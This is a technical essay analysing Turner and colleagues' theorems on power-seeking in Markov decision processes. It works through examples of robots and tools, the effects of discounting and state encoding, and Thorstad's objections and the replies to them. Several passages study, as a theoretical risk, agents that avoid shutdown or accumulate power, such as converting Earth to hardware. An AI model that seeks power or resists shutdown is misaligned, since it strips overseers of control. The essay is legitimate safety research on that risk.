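With discounting, there is some gain from u to t, and it can be substantial for a particular goal. If x5 is worth 1 per visit and everything else is worth 0, then at γ = 0.9 an agent has value 9 at t and 8.1 at u. POWER rises less because it averages over goals, many of which don't need the tool.

Turner and colleagues prove a limit on such differences. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most

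(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × (1 − γ)

Rewards are between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. If the robot can take the key from its hook and hang it back up in one step each, then its POWER in the hall with the key is within 0.01 of its POWER there without it, whatever is behind the lab door.

Most skills and upgrades take longer to acquire, and an agent may be unable to undo them. The lemma about the next state leads to a companion bound for these cases, derived here for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can get from u to t with certainty in m steps. No reward is negative, so the first term of the lemma is at least zero, and each step on the way has at least γ times the POWER of the next. Applying this m times gives

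POWER(u, γ) ≥ γᵐ × POWER(t, γ)

POWER is at most 1, so the rise from u to t is at most 1 − γᵐ, even if the agent cannot return to u. At γ = 0.99, the maximum rise is 0.01 if acquisition takes one step, 0.10 if it takes ten, and 0.63 if it takes a hundred.

A hundred steps is a natural point of comparison because it is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), when γ = 0.99. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives this figure and describes 0.99 as the most common choice in many simulated control tasks. When γ is close to 1 and acquisition takes one effective horizon, the maximum rise is about 1 − 1/e = 0.63. These control tasks run for 1,000 steps when researchers evaluate an agent, so a 100-step acquisition would take up a tenth of the run.

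The maximum depends only on the discount rate and the time that acquisition takes, not on the size of the capability. If the tool opened a million rooms instead of five, the POWER of t would be almost exactly 1, and that of n would still be 2/3. But with one step of crafting at γ = 0.99, the POWER of u would be at least 0.995, so the acquisition could add no more than 0.005. If crafting took a hundred steps and the agent could not stop partway, the POWER of u would be about 0.77, and finishing the tool would add about 0.23. The slower acquisition produces a much larger rise because the agent starts with less POWER, although the finished tool is the same.

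The maximum is tighter for independent uniform rewards. The states along the way have an average reward of 1/2, so the rise is at most (1 − γᵐ) × (POWER(t, γ) − 1/2). In the five-room example at γ = 0.9, this maximum is 0.033. The actual rise is smaller, 0.018, because an agent at u can also settle immediately in x1 or x2. If crafting were its only action, the rise would be exactly 0.033.

Dividing the same period into more steps does not loosen the bound, as long as the modeller adjusts γ to match. A hundred one-second steps at γ = 0.99 and a single hundred-second step at γ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 both allow a rise of at most 0.63.

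The rise can be larger when the agent is not certain to get the tool. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then by the same reasoning the rise after a success is at most 1 − γp. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is 0.99. If the agent can keep trying after each failure, the maximum falls to 0.50, because it already has a good chance of getting the tool.

An agent's POWER already includes the value of anything it could get quickly and reliably, so POWER rises sharply at the moment of acquisition only if the gain was slow or uncertain to obtain. This is reasonable for a robot standing next to a key, but it makes the rise a poor measure of what the key can do. The gap between t and n is a better measure, provided the chance to get the key is really lost at n.

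### How the horizon changes which states rank high

Harris used the same independent uniform rewards in his mazes and coloured each cell by its POWER. The agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Its abilities never changed, so the maps show only how discounting affects the POWER of different positions, but the same effect applies to states that differ in capability.

The smallest map is a three-by-three grid, where the centre has more POWER than the corners. The limiting values follow from the rule for the best of several uniform rewards. As γ approaches 0, only the next step counts, and the agent has five choices at the centre, four at the middle of an edge and three in a corner, which gives POWER of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.75. At γ = 1, the agent can settle in the best of the nine cells wherever it starts, so every cell has POWER 0.90.

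In a larger maze at γ = 0.01, junctions had the most POWER, corridors less and dead ends the least. Junctions had roughly the same POWER wherever they were. Harris compared two junctions that offered the same number of moves. One was at least ten steps from the bottom-right corner, while the other was within seven steps of every cell. At γ = 0.99, the second had more POWER than the first, and a few cells near the middle of the maze had the most. In an irregular maze of 220 cells, he also found that POWER shifted from junctions throughout the maze to central positions as γ increased.

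The ranking of several possible gains will therefore probably depend on γ. A key to three nearby cupboards improves the agent's next move, so it would rank well at low γ. A vehicle that brings distant places closer may rank higher than the key at high γ, even if it offers fewer immediate choices.

Harris describes POWER as concentrating in fewer states when the agent is more farsighted. This describes how states rank by POWER, since the bound keeps the differences between them small. The agent can reach the better-placed junction from any cell in at most seven steps, so at γ = 0.99 no cell's POWER is more than 0.07 below that junction's. Harris notes that the colours in the animated map are scaled to the lowest and highest values in each frame, so a strong contrast can represent a small difference.

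He also writes that a state's POWER always increases with the agent's farsightedness. This is true if the agent can wait in every cell, because it never has to leave a good reward for a worse one, but it is not true in general. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave again at once. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 at γ = 0 to 0.58 at γ = 1. A very short-sighted agent can get the higher of the two rewards at its next step, but a farsighted agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

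In his reply to the reader who raised the baby example, Harris suggested that an agent with a fixed goal would first accumulate POWER and then spend it, like an AI that turns the Earth into computing hardware before making paperclips. This accumulation cannot happen at γ = 1 in a world without randomness, because POWER never rises along any path. With discounting, POWER can rise, and converting a planet would take so many steps that the bound would allow a large increase. A robot that picks up a key on its way to the lab would gain almost no POWER.

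## Applying the power-seeking theorems to the choice to acquire

The theorems of Turner and colleagues compare two actions available to the agent at the same time, such as starting an acquisition and passing it up, so they don't require POWER to rise at the moment of acquisition. They give conditions under which acquiring leads to more POWER for most reward functions, and conditions under which it is optimal for most of them. The propositions and proofs in this section are by Turner and colleagues, and the worked examples are new calculations from their definitions.

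### Counting reassigned rewards

Suppose a world has three states: a shed, a porch and a house. A robot in the shed or the house can never leave. A robot on the porch can stay there or enter the house.

If there is only one possible reward function, POWER involves no averaging. The POWER of the shed is then the shed's reward, and the POWER of the porch is the higher of the rewards for the porch and the house. The table lists every way to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, one each.

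| Reward of shed | Reward of porch | Reward of house | POWER of shed | POWER of porch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The porch has more POWER in four of the six rows. In the last two rows the shed has more, but swapping the rewards of the shed and the porch turns each into a row where the porch has more: 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2, and 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1. Two different rows can't turn into the same one, because a second swap restores the original. The rows that favour the shed therefore can't outnumber those that favour the porch. This argument works for any three rewards, and the proofs of the theorems are more general versions of it.

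The six rows form an orbit, the set of all reward functions made by reassigning the same rewards among the states. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy the reverse, not counting ties. For example, the orbit for rewards of 1, 1 and 0 has three members. The shed and the porch tie in two, and the porch has more POWER in the third.

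Turner and colleagues write this relation as ≥most and apply it to probability distributions over reward functions as well as to single reward functions. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, reassigning rewards among states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member and ≥most becomes an ordinary inequality. With uniformly distributed rewards, for example, the porch has POWER 2/3 and the shed 1/2.

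"Most" is weaker here than in everyday speech, since an even split is enough. The count gives every reassignment equal weight, although Turner and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. The count also depends on how the modeller divides outcomes into states, and it does not settle Thorstad's question of whether agents pursue whatever would help with most goals.

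The comparisons also hold only for pairs. If one tool beats a second for most reward functions, and the second beats a third for most reward functions, it doesn't follow that most reward functions rank the three in that order, because the two majorities may not contain the same reward functions.

### Four results about copies

A robot in the shed can never leave, while a robot on the porch can either stay there for ever or take another option. Turner and colleagues make this comparison precise using F(s), the set of all visit distributions available from state s. A set A contains a copy of a set B if some relabelling φ of the states turns every member of B into a member of A. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs or leave them in place, so applying it twice restores the original labels. In the example, φ swaps the shed and the porch.

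The theorems also leave out journeys that are not the single best choice under any reward function. For instance, a robot that can stay in either of two rooms never does strictly better by alternating between them. F_nd(s) is the set of remaining journeys, which are called non-dominated.

**Proposition 6.6** compares two states:

If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

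The proof uses the swap from the table. Suppose s′ has more POWER than s. After φ reassigns the rewards, s has at least the POWER that s′ had before, and s′ has at most the POWER that s had before, so s now has more POWER than s′.

**Proposition 6.9** compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state. F(s | a) is the set of journeys from s on which the agent takes action a there. If F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′), two conclusions follow at every γ, each with its own condition:

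- Action a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′ for most reward functions, if the agent cannot return to s after taking a′.
- Action a is optimal at least as often as a′, in the sense of ≥most, if the agent can get from s to the states in either branch only by taking a, a′ or an equivalent action at s.

If the agent cannot return to s after a′, every journey through a′ is one visit to s followed by a journey from the next state. Removing that visit from both sets leaves a comparison like the one in Proposition 6.6. To prove the second conclusion, Turner and colleagues swap rewards only within the two branches. No other action leads into those branches, so the swap doesn't affect the value of any third action and can only exchange the roles of a and a′.

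At γ = 1, only long-run behavior matters. A recurrent state distribution (RSD) gives the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. A robot that settles in the lab spends all its time there, and a robot that alternates between two rooms spends half its time in each. RSD(s) is the set of these distributions available from s, and RSD_nd(s) leaves out the dominated ones.

**Proposition 6.12** is the counterpart of Proposition 6.6 for this case:

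If RSD(s) contains a copy of RSD_nd(s′), then POWER(s, 1) ≥most POWER(s′, 1).

POWER at γ = 1 depends only on these long-run distributions, so the same swap proves the result.

**Theorem 6.13** concerns where an agent ends up if it maximises its average reward per step. Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from s. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and the non-dominated RSDs outside both sets share no states with them. Then:

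P(an RSD in D is optimal) ≥most P(an RSD in D′ is optimal)

The proof swaps rewards only among the states that D and D′ use. The other RSDs use different states, so they keep their values.

All four results become stricter if the larger set also contains a non-dominated option outside the copy, because the reverse "most" statement is then false. In Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, this holds for γ strictly between 0 and 1. The inequality is then also strict whenever the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous, bounded distribution.

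### A checklist for an acquisition

The conditions reduce to four questions about a choice between acquiring a capability and passing it up.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the acquiring branch contain a relabelled copy of the other, at least in its final outcomes? | One or more of the results may apply | None of the results favours acquiring |
| Are the branches separate? | The results can compare the two first actions | They can compare only states or final outcomes |
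| Does each option in the copy take as long as its counterpart? | Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 can apply at every γ | They fail when γ is below 1 |
| Is γ equal to 1? | Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 can apply whatever the timing | The timing has to match |

Each result requires the branches to be "separate" in a different sense. To compare the POWER of two actions, the modeller must check that the agent cannot return to the choice after declining the capability. To compare how often the actions are optimal, the modeller must check that no third action leads into either branch. Theorem 6.13 requires that no other long-run pattern shares states with the two sets. A patrol that spends half its time in one of the rooms could violate this condition, because swapping that room's reward would change the patrol's value.

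Many everyday acquisitions fail the test of separation, because the agent can come back for the capability later.

The five-state building, where the robot goes out to the yard or takes the key up to the landing, passes that test, but the two choices take different amounts of time. The robot settles in the yard after one step but needs two to settle in the store or the lab, so no relabelling turns the yard journey into one of the journeys with the key. The results therefore favour taking the key only at γ = 1. If the robot could wait on the landing for ever, swapping the yard and the landing would produce the required copy, and Proposition 6.9 would apply at every γ.

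Turner and colleagues also derive a corollary whose conditions are easier to check. If there are at least two states where an agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal at γ = 1 to end up some other way. Suppose a robot with a nearly flat battery can either recharge and then settle in any of five rooms, or carry on and stop for good at the next step. Carrying on leads to only one terminal state, so recharging is optimal for most reward functions. With independent uniform rewards, the optimality probability of recharging is 5/6.

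### A fork that cannot be undone

In one example of an acquisition that passes every test, a robot stands at a workbench with a single sheet of metal. If it crafts a tool, it moves to state t and can use the tool to enter one of three rooms, y1, y2 or y3. If it hands the metal in, it moves to state n and can enter x1 or x2, which admit only robots without tools. All five rooms are terminal.

| State | Possible next states |
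|---|---|
| Workbench | t (craft) or n (skip) |
| t | y1, y2 or y3 |
| n | x1 or x2 |
| Any room | The same room |

Let φ swap n with t, x1 with y1 and x2 with y2. At γ = 0.9, the journey to x1 has 1 discounted visit to the workbench, 0.9 to n and 8.1 to x1. Relabelling gives 1 to the workbench, 0.9 to t and 8.1 to y1, which the robot can achieve by crafting. The journey to x2 maps to the journey to y2 in the same way. Because the robot can't return to the workbench and has only two actions to choose from, Proposition 6.9 applies at every γ. Crafting also gives the robot the option of y3, which is outside the copy.

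With independent uniform rewards, t has POWER 3/4 and n has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate, because the robot is one step from its final room in both states. At γ = 1, each of the five rooms is equally likely to be the best, and the robot needs the tool to reach three of them, so crafting is optimal with probability 3/5.

At lower discount rates, the rewards of t and n also affect the choice. They are equally likely to favour either action, so they move the probability that crafting is optimal towards one half. This probability is 0.599 at γ = 0.9, 0.562 at γ = 0.5 and 0.5 at γ = 0.

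The majority can be just as narrow when the modeller counts an orbit. Suppose one state is worth 1 and the other seven are worth 0, with γ between 0 and 1. Crafting is best in four cases, when the reward is in t, y1, y2 or y3, and skipping is best in three, when it is in n, x1 or x2. If the reward is at the workbench, the choice makes no difference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves lower bounds showing that the majority grows with the power at stake, and extends the theorems to many agents that are not optimal.

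### When crafting takes extra steps

Suppose crafting takes one step longer, so the robot passes through an unfinished stage c before it reaches t. A relabelling can change which states the robot visits, but not how many visits it makes to each. At γ = 0.9, a robot that skips makes 8.1 discounted visits to its final room and a robot that crafts makes 7.29, so no relabelling of x1 or x2 gives a crafting journey. Proposition 6.9 no longer applies at any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

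Its conclusion about optimality fails as well. Suppose every state is worth 1 except for a single state worth 0. There are nine states, so the orbit has nine members:

| State with reward 0 | Best first action |
|---|---|
| c or t | Skip |
| n | Craft |
| Workbench or any of the five rooms | Either |

The robot can always avoid a worthless room by choosing another, but if it crafts, it has to pass through both c and t. Skipping is therefore better more often, by two to one. If one state is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, crafting is better more often, by five to three. Because the result differs between the two orbits, neither action is optimal for most reward functions in the required sense.

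At γ = 1, only the final rooms matter. The three rooms that need the tool still contain a copy of the other two, so Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 apply however long crafting takes. The POWER values are still 3/4 and 2/3, and the probability that the best room needs the tool is still 3/5.

POWER changes continuously with γ, so for any given distribution, an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. How close depends on the distribution and on the length of the delay. With uniform rewards in every state, if crafting takes e extra steps, the robot's POWER after its first crafting step is

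1/2 + γᵉ/4

This exceeds the 2/3 the robot would have at n only if γᵉ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, crafting seeks more POWER only if it takes at most three extra steps. At γ = 0.99, the limit is forty.

If acquisition can fail, the copy may not exist even at γ = 1. Suppose crafting takes no extra steps but fails one time in ten, leaving the robot in a scrapyard permanently. The robot can be certain of ending up in a given room only if it skips crafting. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to meet.

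The modeller can still calculate the answer for a particular distribution. With uniform rewards, crafting leads to an average POWER of 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.725, which is more than 2/3. Crafting is optimal with probability 0.557. If a failed attempt sent the robot back to the workbench with its metal intact, the robot could keep trying until it succeeded. The final outcomes would then be certain again, and Theorem 6.13 would apply at γ = 1.

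### Where agents end up and what they do first

In the fork, you can tell from the robot's final room whether it made the tool, but this isn't true of every acquisition. In the earlier five-room example, an agent at u can settle at once in x1 or x2, or spend a step crafting and then choose among all five. If it ends up in x1 or x2, you can't tell from the room whether it crafted.

Theorem 6.13 applies, with D containing x3, x4 and x5 and D′ containing x1 and x2. Most reward functions make it optimal to end up in one of the rooms that need the tool, and with uniform rewards the probability is 3/5. Agents with those reward functions have to craft the tool. Agents that prefer x1 or x2 can go there directly or craft first. Both routes earn the same long-run average reward, so the theorem doesn't determine their first action. Turner and colleagues likewise draw conclusions about actions only for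 a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes.

The theorem can also count against acquiring a tool. If the tool opened only one new room, the set {x1, x2} would contain a copy of {x3}. Most reward functions would then make it optimal to end up in a room that can be reached without the tool.

### The price of a delay

Most tools and skills add options without removing old ones, but take time to acquire. The theorems give little guidance about this case when γ is below 1, though a simple formula, derived here rather than taken from the literature, covers it for uniform rewards.

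Suppose an agent can settle immediately in any of N rooms, and crafting gives it access to K more. Each room's reward is an independent uniform draw, and the agent earns nothing anywhere else. Crafting first discounts later rewards by a factor d, which equals γᵐ if crafting adds m steps.

An agent never gains by crafting first if it then settles in a room that was already open. Crafting is therefore strictly best only if d times the best reward among the K new rooms is higher than the best reward among the N old ones. If the best new room is worth x, all N old rooms are worth less than d·x with probability (d·x)ᴺ. The density of the best of K uniform draws is K·xᴷ⁻¹. Multiplying the two and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives

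P(crafting is strictly best) = dᴺ × K/(N + K)

| Rooms open at once (N) | Rooms the tool adds (K) | d = 1 | d = 0.99 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

A value of d = 0.9 corresponds to one extra step at γ = 0.9, or about ten at γ = 0.99.

The fraction K/(N + K) is the chance that the best room requires the tool. The factor dᴺ accounts for the delay and falls quickly as the number of existing options grows. The best of ten open rooms is worth 0.91 on average, but with d = 0.9, even a perfect new room is worth only 0.9 because the agent has to wait for it.

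Since K/(N + K) is always below 1, the probability that crafting is best stays below dᴺ, however many rooms the tool opens. At d = 0.9, an agent with ten open rooms has reason to craft for fewer than 35 per cent of reward functions, even if the tool opens a million more. With six open rooms, the tool has to add at least 96 before crafting is best for more than half of reward functions. With seven, no number of added rooms is enough. At d = 0.99, this happens once the agent has 69 open rooms.

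These figures depend on the assumption of uniform rewards, which makes it likely that some room already open is nearly as good as the best new one. If each goal is instead to be in one particular room, with every other room worth nothing, crafting is best for K/(N + K) of the goals, however long it takes. But if all rooms are worth between 0.9 and 1, crafting is never strictly best at d = 0.9. A modeller therefore has to decide how easily one outcome can replace another before estimating how many goals favour an acquisition. The agent may also receive some reward while it crafts, which would reduce the loss from the delay.

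The formula also applies to the choice at the workbench, because an agent that crafts never gains by going back to rooms it could have entered sooner. If only the final rooms have rewards, one extra crafting step at γ = 0.9 reduces the probability that crafting is best from 0.6 to 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486, which is less than half.

### More POWER, but optimal less often

In the delayed fork, the robot has POWER 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675 after its first crafting step, compared with 0.667 if it skips. Crafting therefore seeks more POWER, even though skipping is optimal for slightly more than half of the reward functions.

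Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition B.1 that the two measures can rank actions in opposite orders like this, and their example has a much larger gap. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

A small example with these numbers shows how this happens. A robot at a gate can enter a corridor that leads to two terminal rooms, or it can go to a workshop, where it can stay for good or go on into the corridor. The robot can end up in three places from the workshop and two from the corridor, so the POWER values are 3/4 and 2/3. But the robot does better to go straight to the corridor unless the workshop is the best of the three places, which it is one time in three. This agrees with the delay formula for N = 2 and K = 1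 as d approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues explain that POWER and optimality probability disagree because POWER depends on a mean, while optimality probability behaves more like a median. In the workshop example, access to the third place raises the average reward by 1/12. This increase comes entirely from one third of the reward functions, under which the agent gains 1/4 on average. Under the other two thirds, the agent loses a little time. At γ = 1 that loss doesn't affect POWER, but it still determines which action is optimal.

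The disagreement extends beyond uniform rewards. Every final outcome available from the corridor is also available from the workshop, so Proposition 6.12 applies without relabelling, and the workshop has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. Turner and colleagues use their example to prove Proposition B.4, which states that an action that seeks more POWER for most distributions need not be optimal for most of them.

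Many capability gains are more like the workshop example than the fork example. A robot might spend an hour building a gripper that opens one rare kind of container. It can then do one more thing than before, so its POWER is higher than if it had lost the chance to build the gripper. For most goals, however, building the gripper only delays the robot by an hour. The teleporting agent from the AXRP interview is an extreme case. With a hundred destinations, uniform rewards and γ = 1, its POWER is 0.9901 with the upgrade and 0.9900 without it.

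The result changes if the agent can acquire the capability without a delay. Suppose the gripper lies beside the robot's usual path, and picking it up takes no time and leaves every other state reachable. Then d = 1 in the delay formula, so taking the gripper is strictly best for a share K/(N + K) of the reward functions. For the rest, taking it or leaving it is equally good.

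## How the counting of states changes the result

In the earlier fork, crafting a tool let the robot into three rooms and skipping let it into two others. With many real tools, some rooms are open either way. Suppose crafting leads to x1, x2 or x3 and skipping leads to x1 or x2, in the same number of steps. The robot can never leave a room it has entered, and only that final room carries a reward. The modeller has to choose whether "in x1 with the tool" and "in x1 without the tool" are two states or one, and this changes how many reward functions favour crafting. Calculations below without a named author are new.

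### One choice, two models

If the capability variable c stays in the state after the robot enters a room, there are five final states, three with the tool and two without. With independent uniform rewards, each is equally likely to be the best, so crafting is optimal with probability 3/5 and skipping with probability 2/5.

If the modeller drops c once the robot is in a room, only three final states remain. A robot that crafts can still go anywhere a robot without the tool can, so skipping crafting is never strictly better. Crafting is strictly better when x3 is the best room, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise, the robot does equally well either way.

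This difference barely affects POWER. In both models, the robot has POWER 3/4 after crafting, when it can reach three final states, and 2/3 after skipping, when it can reach two. Only the workbench's POWER changes, from 5/6 with five final states to 3/4 with three. Proposition 6.9 also favours crafting in both models, so a modeller who only checks its conditions won't notice that anything depends on c.

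The models differ because the first includes agents that care about owning the tool for its own sake. It draws independent uniform rewards for x1 with the tool and x1 without it, and the average gap between two such rewards is 1/3. The average gap between the rewards for two different rooms is also 1/3, so for a typical agent in this model, having the tool in x1 matters as much as being in x1 rather than x2.

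For one fifth of the reward functions in the first model, the best outcome is x3, which requires the tool. For two fifths it is x1 or x2 with the tool, and for the remaining two fifths it is x1 or x2 without it. Agents in the last two groups can enter their favourite room with or without the tool, so they choose based on whether they like owning it. These two groups are the same size and cancel out, so the agents that want x3 create the majority in favour of getting the tool.

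Even a weak preference about owning the tool matters if the robot is otherwise indifferent. Suppose each agent values the rooms as in the second model, but also has a tiny preference for or against owning the tool, with equal probability. Half of the otherwise indifferent agents then craft the tool and half skip it, so crafting is strictly better for 2/3 of reward functions and skipping for 1/3.

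A delay can make the two models give different answers about the majority. In the last two rows of the table, crafting takes one extra step and γ = 0.99.

| | Tool recorded in the final rooms | Tool not recorded there |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting strictly better, no delay | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Skipping strictly better, no delay | 0.40 | 0 |
| Crafting strictly better, one-step delay | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Skipping strictly better, one-step delay | 0.41 | 0.67 |

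The delay gives agents that were indifferent a reason to skip. Most reward functions in the first model favour crafting and most in the second favour skipping, although the robot, the tool and the rooms are the same.

### Useless gadgets and an unread blog

Recording more about the robot's possessions can also create a strong preference for useless things. Suppose the robot can walk straight to x1 or x2, or first pass through a workshop without taking any longer, and pick up any combination of four useless gadgets there. With 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each room, a model that records the gadgets has 32 final states, 30 of which require a visit to the workshop. Visiting is strictly better for 30/32, or 94 per cent, of reward functions in this model, but for none in a model that records only the rooms.

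Adding detail to the states can also favour skipping the tool. Suppose a robot that skips crafting keeps its sheet of metal and can carry it in either of two compartments. If the modeller records the compartment, the robot can reach four final states after skipping and three after crafting. Skipping is then optimal with probability 4/7, and POWER is 4/5 after skipping, compared with 3/4 after crafting.

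A reader of Turner's early work objected that choices like these are arbitrary, and gave the example of a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, each state contains the student's entire history. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the state diagram is a tree that branches the same way everywhere. With independent, identically distributed rewards, all states at the same stage have the same POWER, whatever the student has learned or acquired.

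The same thing happens at the workbench if the robot has three buttons. After crafting, the buttons lead to x1, x2 and x3. After skipping, the first leads to x1 and the other two lead to x2. Without a log, those two buttons are equivalent, so the robot has only two options after skipping. If the state includes a log of the buttons pressed, "x2 by the second button" and "x2 by the third button" are different states. The robot can then reach three final states whether it crafts or skips, so both choices have POWER 3/4 and crafting is optimal with probability 1/2. The tool still lets the robot reach x3, but having it is no longer an advantage in the model.

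### Turner's reply, and an agent nobody has built

Turner once accepted the objection but later rejected it. When engineers train an agent, they decide what inputs it receives and what outputs it can produce. These encodings of states and actions, together with the way the task works, determine the MDP. In the video game Pac-Man, a critic might propose that being caught by the red ghost is actually an astronomical number of different final states. Turner answered that this is a false claim about the agent's encoding. If it were true, optimal policies would tend to let Pac-Man die, because dying would give the agent so many final states to choose from.

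The reply works well for an agent that already exists. If a game shows the player's inventory on the final screen and the agent receives the screen as its input, the tool belongs in the final states. The modeller can check this without running the agent. Turner also agreed that a complete log of actions makes POWER equal, and argued that most goals over such a world favour no particular action. Goals that ignore the log favour some actions, but they are a small and unusual subset of the goals that the logged states allow.

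Another reader pointed out that someone still has to choose the encodings. Turner replied that a forecaster can consider the encodings that engineers might use, assign a distribution of reward functions to each, and see what the theory predicts. He thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice.

The Markov property sets a minimum amount of detail for the state but no maximum. The state must include a capability variable recording the robot's tool for as long as the tool affects what the robot's actions do. Once the robot is shut in its final room, the tool makes no difference to what happens next, so the modeller may keep the variable or drop it.

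The rest depends on how the agent's input encodes the tool, which nobody knows yet. The agent might receive an inventory list, a camera image in which the tool is sometimes visible, or a text summary that doesn't mention it. Let p be the probability that the encoding records the tool in the final rooms. In the example with the one-step delay, Turner's procedure gives a probability of 0.327 + 0.261p that crafting is best, which exceeds one half only if p is above about two thirds. A forecaster with no view about the encoding therefore can't tell whether crafting is more likely than not to be best in this example.

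Even if we know the encoding, we know only which goals are possible. A camera may distinguish thousands of images of x1, with the tool in different corners of the room, but an agent trained to get to x1 may well treat them all alike. Giving each image an independent reward is a further assumption about the agent's goals.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this weakness against the theorems. In his initial example, an agent can enter one of two small rooms or a state where it is permanently shut down. Most reward functions favour a room because the rooms offer more options. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could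 do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

Suppose the robot in the original workbench example, which involved five different rooms, has a third choice, a Dreamland with 95 final states. At γ = 1 and with independent uniform rewards, the best of the 100 final states is in Dreamland with probability 0.95, so the tool now makes little difference.

Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by teaching agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with a thousand makes little difference to the agent, then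 shutdown being a single state can't be a good reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

A defender can resist both halves of this objection. Even if most reward functions favour Dreamland, that does not provide a working safeguard, because the majority is over all possible reward functions, and designers would be training an agent with a particular goal. A robot trained to deliver coffee has no more reason to count sheep after learning about Dreamland than before. But this defence also weakens the argument that agents will avoid shutdown, because that majority is over all possible reward functions too.

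The better defence accepts the second half and changes what the modeller counts. The modeller can choose a distribution over reward functions that each give all of Dreamland's states the same reward. Dreamland then counts as one of six outcomes and has a 1/6 probability of being the robot's best. Counting still works, but the modeller now needs to know which outcomes the agent would value differently. The theorems were attractive partly because they seemed not to need this information.

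The four useless gadgets are a small version of Dreamland, because they multiply the final states without adding a new place to go. A modeller who finds that most reward functions favour a capability gain should therefore repeat the calculation with the capability variable removed from the final states. After this change, the gadgets no longer have any advantage. The tool still has one in the example without a delay, because it adds x3 as a new place to go.

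### From permuted rewards to an actual agent

Thorstad's other objection applies even if everyone agrees on the states. A claim about most reward functions describes what an agent would do if its rewards were reassigned, but the agent acts on the rewards it has. His example is an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to anything else. This agent prefers to be shut down, even though many reassignments of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown.

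Thorstad doubts the natural response, which is that the agent could easily have had different values, so other agents trained in similar ways probably will. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think he could easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the number of ways to assign the values that favour a crime from one of two to 18 of 24. But nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and moral learning were not a random draw from the 24. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a capable agent that learns its values from reasonable, if imperfect, training.

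Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the point. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, a fact the count leaves out. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

A stronger answer would consider how agents acquire their goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimal policies with any decision procedure that takes an adjustable parameter, such as a training process that takes a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed permutation turns every parameter that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If n permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour the second set as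 favour the first.

Their simplest example is a Pac-Man game with three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and survival in four. Survival can also be the more common choice when decisions aren't optimal. For example, a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1 chooses survival for the other five. A procedure that always chooses death, by contrast, isn't retargetable.

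This answers critics who say real agents are never optimal, but it only partly answers Thorstad. Turner and Tadepalli require the permuted parameters to be among those the procedure allows. If training can produce only some goals, a permuted goal may fall outside that set, and then the counting argument doesn't hold. They also caution that a trained agent may not pursue the reward function used to train it.

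Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the closest reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, and that every goal compatible with the rewards it received is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. They prove that the goal can be changed to favour avoiding shutdown by reassigning only rewards that training left open, and conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

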